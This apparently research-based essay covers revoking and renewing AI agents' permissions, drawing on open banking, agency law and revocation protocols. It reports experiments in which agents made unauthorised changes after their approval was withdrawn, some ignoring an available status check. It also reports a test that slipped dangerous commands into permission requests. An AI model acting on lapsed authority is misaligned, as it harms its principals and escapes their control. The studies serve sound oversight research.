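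Later data don't show whether customers now think about their answers. *Open Banking and Open Finance in the UK* (Murray and Buckenham, 2025) reports around 13.3 million active UK open banking users in March 2025, but that total includes people who only made payments. The share who decline when a provider asks them would be more useful. The EU instead lengthened its interval to 180 days, according to SaasAnt's *UK vs EU Open Banking Consent*. PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA plans a framework for AI agents in finance that covers delegated authority, so the FCA may soon face the question again.

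### California and the principal who cannot answer

A customer who ignores a renewal request can usually fix the problem later, but someone who has lost the capacity to decide can't. California once put a seven-year limit on the durable power of attorney for health care, which appoints someone to make medical decisions if the principal no longer can. Such a limit makes people reconsider whom they trust.

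California suspended the expiry while a principal lacked capacity and so couldn't renew. *Health Care Decisions Law* (2001), a staff memorandum from the California Law Revision Commission, which recommends changes in state law, describes this rule as "not believed to have worked well, if it was observed at all". The memorandum gives no figures, but it notes the difficulty that capacity can come and go and people may dispute it. A hospital that found an eight-year-old document would have had to work out whether the patient had capacity when the seven years ran out.

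California dropped the seven-year limit. Cook (2008), in *California Natural Death Act*, explains that a health-care power there now lasts indefinitely unless the document sets a term. The Health Care Decisions Law replaced the earlier legislation on 1 July 2000.

In 2001 the Commission's staff proposed a much shorter limit of 30 days on a patient's oral choice of a "surrogate" to make medical decisions. The new law let patients name a surrogate just by telling the health-care provider in charge of their treatment, and the choice lasted for the course of the illness or the stay in the institution. A nursing-home stay could last for years, and an illness such as diabetes might never end. The staff worried that outdated choices would stay in patients' records. A 30-day limit would still give patients time to sign a formal power of attorney.

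They admitted that the 30-day limit was arbitrary. They would have preferred 60 days but couldn't make a strong case for any period. They also couldn't solve the problem of patients losing capacity within the 30 days. A patient who became incapable on day ten would have lost the chance to sign anything, so expiry on day 30 would defeat the purpose of the limit. But if incapacity paused the limit, the choice could last for years, which was the original worry. Their draft kept the 30 days and didn't allow for a pause.

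The staff also expected the surrogate to keep some influence in most cases after the limit expired, since doctors would often have consulted that person anyway. The draft stated that expiry would not affect any role the surrogate had under other laws or medical practice. An AI agent could also keep some influence after its Acme permission lapsed, though less by design, if it still had its bank access and a broader permission.

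An agent can't tell from an unanswered question whether the principal is in a coma, on holiday or ignoring it, and it shouldn't try to work out which. A firm can pass the question to another officer. A sole trader needs to choose a second person in advance and list the few payments, such as insurance and rent, that should continue if neither of them answers.

### Subscriptions and replacement cards

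A monthly subscription has the opposite default to open banking, because payments continue if the customer does nothing. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses card replacements to measure how many of those payments people still want. When a card expires or is lost, the issuer sends a new one, and the customer typically has to give the new details to each subscription service, so that month the subscription ends if the customer does nothing.

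The three economists used transaction records from a large US card network to study ten subscription services, including entertainment, security and newspapers. They followed customers whose cards the issuer replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after they signed up. A service lost an average of about 2% of its original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8% a month in the two months around a card replacement.

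Customers' spending on groceries and petrol on the replaced card recovered completely, so they hadn't stopped using it. That makes it less likely that they had just moved their subscriptions to another card.

Einav and colleagues then estimated how much revenue came from people who would have cancelled sooner. In one model, subscribers made an active choice in only 18% of months on average. This inattention raised the services' revenue by 14% to 230%, and by 87% on average, compared with what they would have earned if customers had decided afresh each month. Customers of the worst-affected service stayed for 14.2 months, but would have stayed for only 3.9 if they had been attentive.

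In the other model, customers know they are paying but find it a nuisance to cancel. This model fits the data about as well for half the services and slightly worse for the rest, and it puts the average increase at 120%. The card data can't separate the two causes, though Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more. The cause matters because a reminder helps someone who has forgotten a payment, but someone put off by the cancellation process needs an easier way to cancel. Strulov-Shlain makes the same point in *Discussion*, a set of slides on the study.

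Requiring services to obtain an active choice every six months would cut the excess revenue by 45% in the first model and 48% in the second, leaving just over half of it. These estimates assume that prices and the number of people signing up stay the same. But some customers do anticipate their own inertia. Einav and colleagues cite a newspaper experiment by Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain in which fewer people signed up if the subscription renewed automatically.

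The card study suggests that many lapses are welcome, but the open banking figures suggest that many others are unwelcome. About a fifth of the accounts that stopped paying a service for at least two months started paying again within the 25-month study period. At Boskovich's firm, over half of the users who didn't reauthenticate logged in again. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first includes people who cancelled on purpose and logging in takes less commitment than paying again. Still, they are a reason not to treat every lapse or renewal as a decision.

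Dana's permission has no card that expires, so without a rule or an event to prompt the question, Lee may never have to choose.

### How people answer AI agents

Coding agents already ask their users for permission many times a day. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports an earlier figure from the company of 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove people are careless, since most commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may read a plan more carefully because it describes a whole piece of work, though they may also reject one because they would do the job differently.

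Anthropic tested people's attention more directly. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

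The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the result, because it was promoting auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. None of this measures how people answer questions about old instructions, but the fall from 17% to 5% is a good reason to expect that the fiftieth renewal question in a sitting will get less thought than the first.

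Asking too often can also lead users to store more permissions. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either run Claude Code in a mode that skips permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If a tool's approvals never expire, each such click adds another instruction to revalidate later.

Anthropic dealt with some of these old permissions without asking anyone. Many users had written rules broad enough to let the agent run almost any program. Auto mode suspends those rules because they would let commands bypass the classifier. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again if the user switches to another mode. This re-scoping suits permissions that are obviously too broad, but a classifier that looks for dangerous commands may not flag an ordinary payment made under a lapsed permission.

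### What silence should mean

Suppose the firm asks Lee whether to keep the Acme permission, and Lee doesn't reply. The permission could end, as access does in open banking, or continue, as a subscription does. The better choice depends on whether it would do more harm to end a permission Lee wanted to keep or to continue one Lee wanted to end.

Let p be the chance that the firm no longer wants the instruction, A the cost of wrongly acting on it and S the cost of wrongly stopping. Silence should end the instruction if pA is greater than (1 − p)S, which means p is greater than S ÷ (A + S). If an unwanted payment to Acme would cost $1,900 and wrongly stopping would cost $100 in late fees and staff time, the threshold is 100 ÷ 2,000, or 5%.

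The earlier example assumed a 2% chance each month of a change that nobody notices. At that rate, the chance that an unnoticed change has happened passes 5% in the permission's third month, so a 90-day rule would be about right. If the firm's event list catches three-quarters of the changes, that chance doesn't pass 5% until the eleventh month, and a yearly rule would do almost as well.

The answer is very different for an insurance premium. If an unwanted premium would waste $200 but a lapse would expose the firm to an expected loss of $1,800, the threshold for stopping payment is a 90% chance that the premium is unwanted. If nobody replies, the agent should therefore keep paying and ask someone else. It should treat prohibitions the same way, keeping them in force while it asks.

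Lee's silence is some evidence of what Lee wants, though these calculations ignore it. The evidence seems weak, because some users who failed to reauthenticate then logged in again.

A third design avoids most of these questions. The agent asks only when an old instruction is about to have a serious effect, such as a payment, a deletion or a message to a customer. Lee can then see the invoice and account number, which makes the question more like one of Claude's plans than a routine permission request. The agent can ask about a ban in the same way when the ban blocks something. It would never ask about unused permissions, so those need a separate rule that lets them lapse, like banks' rules for dormant direct debits.

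The drawback is that the question arrives when somebody is waiting for the work, so Lee may be tempted to approve quickly. Asking a week before the payment is due would help. The design also works only if something recognises that an action is costly. Agents often act before they ask, so the payment system, rather than the agent, should trigger the question.

The number of questions differs greatly between the designs. Suppose a user has 60 stored instructions that all remain in force for a year, and each answer restarts the expiry period for that instruction. Twelve of the instructions permit something costly, and the agent uses each of those once a month.

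| When the agent asks | Calculation | Questions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every 90 days, for every instruction | 60 × 365 ÷ 90 | About 243 |
| Every year, for every instruction | 60 × 1 | 60 |
| At every costly use | 12 × 12 | 144 |
| At a costly use, if nobody has confirmed the instruction for 90 days | 12 × 4 | 48 |
| At a costly use, if nobody has confirmed it for a year | 12 × 1 | 12 |

The count excludes questions prompted by an event, such as a new bank account, or by a ban that blocks something. Asking at every costly use produces more questions than the yearly rule, so this design saves effort only if a recent answer also covers later uses. The user gets about one question a week if answers expire after 90 days and one a month if they expire after a year, but with the yearly limit the firm relies on its event list and payment checks to catch most changes in between.

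A firm could instead ask all 60 questions in one sitting every 90 days, much as one answer in open banking can cover several accounts, and interrupt people only four times a year. But the last ten questions would come after fifty others, and at that point Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands. It would be better to ask only about the twelve costly permissions, with a separate answer for each and no button to renew them all.

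The wording of the request probably matters as well. Lee has nothing to judge if the agent asks, "Memory entry 14 is 240 days old. Renew?" A message such as "Dana let me pay Acme without asking, and I have paid eight invoices since January" at least shows Lee what a yes would continue. Researchers could compare the two wordings on real renewal decisions, using instructions that the firm already knows should be renewed or dropped.

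A firm could also check its own renewals by adapting Anthropic's test. It could occasionally add to the list a permission it knows is obsolete, such as one to pay a supplier that closed two years ago, and make sure that renewing it has no effect. If Lee renews that permission, the firm has little reason to trust the other answers Lee gave that day.

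## Who bears the loss when authority has ended but nobody has been told

If Lee decides to end the Acme permission, some time will pass before everyone who relies on it finds out, and a payment may leave the bank in the meantime. Courts have long dealt with gaps like this, mostly in cases about people who died or lost their mental capacity, and they have not always put the loss on the same party.

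### Boots, shoes and a defamation case

In Drew v Nunn (1879), a husband had led a trader to believe that his wife could buy goods on his credit. He fell ill, assigned all his income to her and let her draw on his bank account, and then became insane. While he was in a mental home, she ordered boots and shoes from the trader and didn't pay. The trader had no notice of the husband's condition. After the husband recovered, the trader sued him, and the English Court of Appeal made him pay.

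According to Higgins's *The Effect of Insanity on Agency Transactions*, the three judges agreed on little else. Lord Justice Brett thought the husband's insanity had ended the wife's authority, but that when one of two innocent people must bear a loss, it should fall on the one whose representation caused it. Lord Justice Cotton saw no need to decide whether her authority had ended, because the husband stayed liable until the trader had notice. Lord Justice Bramwell thought that insanity short of dementia left her authority intact.

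The next day, the court heard a separate claim from a butcher who had sold the wife meat, according to the 1879 report *Supreme Court of Judicature, November 23*. To prevent such claims, somebody would have had to warn every shop she used.

*Yonge v Toynbee* (1910) put the loss on the agent instead. Toynbee hired the solicitors Wontner & Sons to defend him against a defamation claim, and wrote to tell the claimant's lawyers. He became insane before the claim formally began, but Wontner & Sons didn't know, so they accepted the court papers and filed a defence. When they found out, they told the other side, and the claimant asked the court to strike out the proceedings and make the solicitors pay her costs. Two lower decisions refused to make them pay, but the Court of Appeal ordered them to.

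The court relied on Collen v Wright (1857). Under that case, anyone who claims to contract on behalf of someone else implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so. If they don't, they have to compensate the other party, even if they honestly believed they had it. Law Gazette explains that a solicitor who continues to act in a case promises that their authority still exists, unless the other side knows it doesn't or the solicitor disclaims the promise.

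Reynolds, in *Breach of Warranty of Authority in Modern Times*, points out that this strict liability conflicts with the idea that professionals are liable only for negligence. It can apply even when the solicitors might not reasonably have discovered a fraud, according to Estates Gazette. A 2005 judgment quoted in 33 Bedford Row's *Solicitor issuing claim without authority (Collatory Case)* confirms that a court can order the solicitor to pay by a summary procedure.

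Some textbooks reconcile the two cases by saying the husband had presented his wife to the trader as his agent. Higgins rejects this, because Toynbee too had presented his solicitors to the claimant's lawyers, in writing. A better explanation is that an insane person could make a binding contract with someone who didn't know of the insanity, but couldn't conduct a lawsuit without a representative appointed by the court. On this view, the wife could still bind her husband to a purchase, but nothing Wontner & Sons did in court could bind Toynbee.

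### Authority that ends for the agent but not for the supplier

Higgins separates an agent's authority from its power to bind the principal, and gives the example of a collector who asks a friend to bid up to £75 for an antique table and writes to the auctioneers about the arrangement. The day before the sale, the collector finds a similar table elsewhere and cancels, but tells only the friend. The friend buys the table in the collector's name anyway, because he thinks £40 is too good a price to miss. The friend had no authority to bid, but the collector still has to pay the auctioneers because he never told them he had cancelled. He can then claim the loss from his friend.

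Section 3.11 of the American Law Institute's Restatement reaches the same result. The end of actual authority "does not by itself end any apparent authority", which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorised. If a firm sacks its buyer at noon and she places an ordinary order at two with a regular supplier that does not know she has been sacked, the firm generally has to honour the order.

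In the Restatement, this rule matters mainly for agents who know their authority has ended. Under sections 3.08 and 3.10, an agent who has no notice of a revocation or of the principal's incapacity still has actual authority, so Wontner & Sons would probably not have broken any promise.

NCCUSL's Uniform Power of Attorney Act goes further in protecting people who don't know that authority has ended. Under section 110(d), the end of a power of attorney doesn't take effect against an agent or anyone else who acts under it in good faith without actual knowledge that it has ended. If a son uses his mother's power of attorney to sell her car on Tuesday, unaware that she died on Monday, the sale binds her estate. The official comment adds that the estate is bound even if the son knew, as long as the buyer didn't. Section 110(e) applies the same rule when a principal becomes incapacitated and the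 power was not meant to survive incapacity.

Section 119 protects anyone who accepts an acknowledged power, meaning one signed before a notary or similar official, in good faith and without actual knowledge that the power has ended or was never valid. Higgins describes a 1904 Australian case without such protection, in which a wife used a void power of attorney to sell her insane husband's shares. He recovered and sued, and the companies had to restore his shareholding, although the court thought they could claim against the wife.

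Third parties often refused to accept powers of attorney, so the drafters made them liable under section 120 of the Act for refusing without a good reason. In exchange, the drafters excused them from investigating the agent. The Act relies on the agent's duties and on court review to deal with abuse.

### Who has a reason to prevent the loss

Each rule gives a different person a reason to close the gap.

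| Rule | Who usually pays | What that person has reason to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew v Nunn and section 3.11 | The principal | Tell third parties as soon as the authority ends | A principal who is dead or incapacitated can't tell anyone |
| Yonge v Toynbee | The agent | Keep checking on the principal, or disclaim the promise | The agent pays even if no reasonable check would have helped |
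| Sections 110(d) and 119 | The principal or the estate | Choose the agent carefully and tell everyone who has seen the document | Agents and third parties have little reason to look for bad news |

The last weakness matters more for software than for people. The Restatement requires notice, but the Uniform Act requires actual knowledge, which an unread message doesn't give. If an AI provider were responsible only for cancellations its agent "knew" about, it could reduce its liability by having the agent check for messages less often. The good-faith requirement might catch a provider that did this on purpose, but probably not one whose product was just slow.

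Under strict liability, a provider would have to pay for every action taken after an instruction lapsed, so it would constantly ask customers to confirm their instructions. People readily approve frequent requests, so the extra questions might not prevent many losses. The provider would also raise its prices to cover changes of mind that it had no way to discover.

Section 4-405 of the UCC avoids some of this difficulty by giving a bank a reasonable opportunity to act after it learns of a customer's death. Software needs a similar allowance, but how long it lasts should depend on how quickly the software can stop the work.

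### Stopping work that is already under way

Suppose the agent places the Acme payment in another company's queue, and a minute later Lee clicks "cancel". The agent confirms that it has stopped, its login no longer works and its program closes, but the other company's system still sends the money. Zhou and Zhang warn that a second agent can also carry on after the first has changed its plan, and that a retry can repeat an action when nobody knows whether the first attempt worked.

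*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, September 2026) proposes a way to establish that work under a withdrawn authority has stopped, a goal it calls "quiescence". The authority is quiescent when nothing can use it to produce a new effect and the records account for any effects that got through before the cut-off. Other work can continue, including the same agent's work for someone whose authority is still in force.

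The procedure has four main steps:

1. A central ledger retires the authority at a definite moment. Nobody can issue new permissions under it after that.
2. Every system that can produce an effect, such as a payment service, puts up a "fence" that rejects later requests relying on the retired authority.
3. Each system lists the tasks, credentials, queued messages and reservations that depended on the authority. It closes each one, moves it to another valid authority, or records that it went through before the fence was up.
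4. A verifier matches every message that one system sent with a record that the recipient accepted it, rejected it or let it expire.

The last step is necessary because two systems can both correctly report that they have nothing left to do while a message is travelling between them. The first might report an empty outbox just before it sends a payment request, and the second might report an empty inbox just before the request arrives.

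The verifier's verdict is quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate. If a payment service doesn't answer, the verdict stays indeterminate however long the firm waits. Zhu and Wang argue that no protocol can do better with a service that reveals nothing about its pending work, because a service that has stopped may look exactly like one that is about to act.

The researchers tested the design on 17 cases, and all came out as planned. The most informative cases compared ways of stopping an action that the agent had already scheduled. In both cases where the controller only sent a cancellation, the system acknowledged it but still let the action through. Retiring the authority without a fence also let the action through. With the fence in place, the system rejected the action in both cases, and in two more that involved a restart and a program with outdated information. A separately written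 checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had falsified.

The tests ran on one local system with dummy actions and did not contact any bank or outside service. They therefore show that the fence works as Zhu and Wang designed it, but not how often real payment services would let a cancelled payment through. They still give Lee good reason not to treat "cancelled" on a screen as proof that the money will stay where it is.

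### Withdrawing one approval out of several

Lee may not be the only person who authorised the work. Suppose Lee and the warehouse manager have each authorised a shared purchasing agent, which uses another company's agent to book deliveries. If Lee withdraws authority, the purchasing agent should stop working for Lee but can keep working for the warehouse manager.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat each approval as a link in a graph. An agent is authorised if at least one unbroken chain of links connects it to a trusted starting point. Withdrawing link *e* from graph *G* should stop only these agents:

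T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that at least one chain reaches before the withdrawal, and reach(G \ {e}) is the set still reached afterwards. The difference is the set of agents reached only by chains that passed through Lee's approval.

Two simpler methods get this wrong. Cancelling the agent Lee authorised and everything below it would also stop the warehouse manager's deliveries. If Lee alone had authorised the purchasing agent, cancelling only within the firm's own systems would leave the other company's delivery agent running.

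Liu and colleagues replayed 1,960 withdrawals in workflows built with LangGraph, a common tool for connecting agents. The first method stopped exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases, and the second in 49.0%. VERA was right every time because its formula also defined the right answer. The workloads were controlled examples, so the percentages may differ in ordinary business use.

Simultaneous withdrawals cause a subtler error. If Lee and the warehouse manager both withdraw their approval and the software checks each withdrawal separately, the other approval still appears to be in place each time, so the software stops no one. In randomly generated graphs, handling withdrawals separately failed to stop at least one agent in about 21% of the sampled cases. The software has to remove all the withdrawn links before checking which agents are still authorized.

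The formula is unsuitable when an action needs two signatures, because losing either one should stop the action. VERA also leaves out how news that authority has ended reaches the systems that need it. Liu and colleagues suggest that whoever builds that part should plan for v(TTL + δ) actions on outdated authority, where v is the agent's rate of work, TTL is how long a system may rely on stored information and δ is how long the news takes to spread. An agent that makes two purchases a minute, with a TTL of five minutes and a one-minute delay, could make 12 purchases after its authority ended, putting $600 of the firm's money at risk if each purchase cost $50.

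### Checking the permission as the money leaves

A payment made after permission has ended is easiest to stop if the system checks the permission in the same step that sends the money, so that nothing can change in between. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* calls this commit-time authorization. At that moment, the system must find one complete justification for the exact action. The approval must still be in force, the facts it depended on must still be true, any earlier steps must be finished, and the request must match what the person approved.

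A single live approval has to cover every part of the payment. Suppose Dana's January approval is still live but covers only Acme's old bank account, and in August somebody approves the new account and then withdraws that approval. A poorly designed system might check separately whether Acme has a live approval and whether anyone has ever approved the new account. Both checks would pass, although no live approval covers a payment to the new account.

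Such mismatches happen in real products. The paper examines 17 security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, whose makers have since fixed all the reported flaws. In 12 cases, the product did something the user's approval didn't cover. In the other five, an approval stayed in effect after a relevant change, such as someone rewriting a script the user had approved.

An experiment with five models tested whether agents would stop by themselves when someone withdrew an approval mid-task or changed a fact the approval depended on. Each model did 36 runs with no signal, 36 with a notice and 36 with a status tool. The table shows how many of each 36 runs ended with an unauthorised change for four of the models. The fifth, Claude Fable 5, followed a similar pattern but refused many of the tasks.

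| Model | No signal | A notice arrives | A status tool is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

In 22 of the 36 runs, the agent had no way to discover the change, so the first column doesn't measure carelessness. The last column is more worrying, because Sonnet could have looked up the status at any time but did so after the change in only 12 of the 36 runs. Notifying an agent therefore works much better than letting it check for itself. But a notice can still come too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, the agent had already submitted its change by the time a notice could arrive.

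A check outside the model doesn't depend on the agent noticing that its approval has ended. In a software-release test, the three strongest models made 12 attempts to publish code after someone had silently withdrawn approval. All 12 went through when the release system didn't check the approval, and none did when it checked. The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

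A single check is harder when one organisation holds the approval and another sends the money, because the bank can't freeze the firm's records while it makes a payment. In the paper's solution, the firm issues a reservation, a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact payment. But if Lee cancels after the firm has issued the reservation, the bank can still use it until it expires. If the reservation lasts 30 seconds and each clock is accurate to within a second, the payment could go out up to 32 seconds after the firm issued the reservation. To stop the bank using a reservation after Lee cancels, the firm would need a way to cancel reservations, or the two systems would have to complete the payment together.

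### Sending the cancellation to the other side

Acme learns nothing from any of these checks, and the outcome under section 3.11 depends on what Acme can reasonably believe. A November proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), addresses this directly. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite both section 3.11 and Drew v Nunn, and argue that conventional notice is too slow for an agent that deals with many counterparties at machine speed.

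Under AULA, a registry ties each AI agent to a legally responsible person or organisation. Each participating organisation runs a checkpoint, which the proposal calls a "legal interlock", to check an agent's credentials before dealing with it. If Lee revokes the agent's authority, the firm's system sends the revocation to Acme's checkpoint, which turns the agent away. The revocation also invalidates the credentials of any agents working under the first one.

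If the message doesn't arrive, Acme's checkpoint can keep accepting the credential until it expires, so the expiry time limits how long Acme could still rely on it. The system also records when the authority ended and when the agent stopped, which would help in a dispute over a few minutes.

The firm and Acme can agree in their contract that a revocation counts as notice once the system has recorded it, even if nobody at Acme has read it. They can also agree in advance who pays for anything that happens in the gap. A company outside the arrangement hasn't agreed to any of this, and Blycha and colleagues accept that legislation would have to decide whether a registry entry counts as notice to outsiders.

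AULA could lengthen the gap, because it enforces any notice period in the contract before a revocation takes effect. Section 3.10 imposes no such delay, and a firm should keep the power to suspend payments immediately, even if it owes Acme a month's warning before ending the contract. AULA is also still a design, with testing listed as future work and full technical specifications for its messages not yet published.

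### What a late cancellation can't undo

A fence can't reverse a payment that went through before the fence was in place. Zhu and Wang's procedure records such a payment, but recovering the money is a separate task that may need Acme's cooperation. None of these systems can undo the disclosure of a confidential price list that the agent has already emailed, or reverse physical work that a contractor has finished.

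They also act only after someone or something reports that the authority has ended. The principals of the wife in Drew v Nunn and of Wontner & Sons had lost the capacity to instruct anyone, but nobody had cancelled her authority or dismissed the firm. If a sole trader has a stroke on Monday, the AI agent will still pass every check on Tuesday, because the approval on record is unchanged. Faster revocation would help only after a relative or a doctor had reported the stroke.

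### A payment four minutes after Lee cancels

Suppose Acme's September invoice, for a $1,900 maintenance visit in October, is genuine and shows the usual bank details. Acme treats payment as the order for the visit. The agent queues the payment at 9:58. Lee cancels Dana's permission at 10:00, and the money leaves the bank at 10:04. Lee tells Acme about the cancellation at 11:00.

The firm has bought a visit it no longer wants. If the invoice had been for work Acme had already done, the firm would have owed the money and there would be little to dispute. But Acme has received such payments every month since January, so it had good reason to think this one was an order too. Drew v Nunn and section 3.11 both suggest that the firm should bear the loss. Current law would probably reach the same result more directly, by treating the AI agent as the firm's tool and the payment as the firm's own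 act.

Making the firm pay is also a sensible starting point, because at 10:00 only the firm knew that Lee had changed plans, and it could have phoned Acme straight away. But the loss needn't be the full $1,900. If Acme has only booked a technician by 11:00, it could refund the money and keep, say, $150 for the cancelled booking. The trader in Drew v Nunn, by contrast, had already handed over the shoes. Apparent authority alone wouldn't oblige Acme to give a refund, so the firm should put a refund term in the contract.

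Making Acme bear the whole loss would give it a reason to phone every customer before accepting an order. Most of those calls would be unnecessary because the problem is rare, and Acme knows less than anyone about what happens inside the firm. But if notice of the cancellation had reached Acme at 10:01, it couldn't reasonably have treated a payment at 10:04 as an order, and it should return the money. If the firm later learns that Acme is still preparing for the visit by mistake, the firm should tell it. Under section 2.05 of the Restatement, staying silent about someone's mistaken belief can itself create liability.

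The case for making the AI provider bear the loss depends on what its software did at 10:00. A rule like the one in Yonge v Toynbee would treat the provider as having promised Acme that the agent was authorised. But as Higgins points out, a third party doesn't need that promise when the principal is bound anyway. Acme has its order, so the dispute is between the firm and the provider.

If the provider's software told Lee that the permission was cancelled but left the payment in the queue, the provider should pay. It controlled the queue, and its message gave Lee a reason not to call the bank. The provider shouldn't pay for the time before Lee's cancellation reached it, or for a short delay that it had disclosed. A contract could divide the loss like this:

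| When the payment goes out | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Before the cancellation reaches the provider | The firm |
| After that, but within the stopping time the provider has promised | The firm |
| After the promised stopping time | The provider |
| After Acme has notice | Acme returns the money, and if it can't, the rows above apply |

The provider would bear the loss on the 10:04 payment if it had promised a stopping time of one minute, but the firm would bear it if the promised time were ten minutes. A provider held to a short limit would have a good reason to build the fence that Zhu and Wang describe, and the firm would still have a reason to tell Acme quickly. The firm would need its own copy of the time records, because otherwise the provider would hold most of the evidence about its own delay.

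The firm could also hold each of the agent's payments for an hour. A monthly maintenance bill can wait that long, and Lee could have stopped this payment at 10:00, while the money was still in the firm's account.
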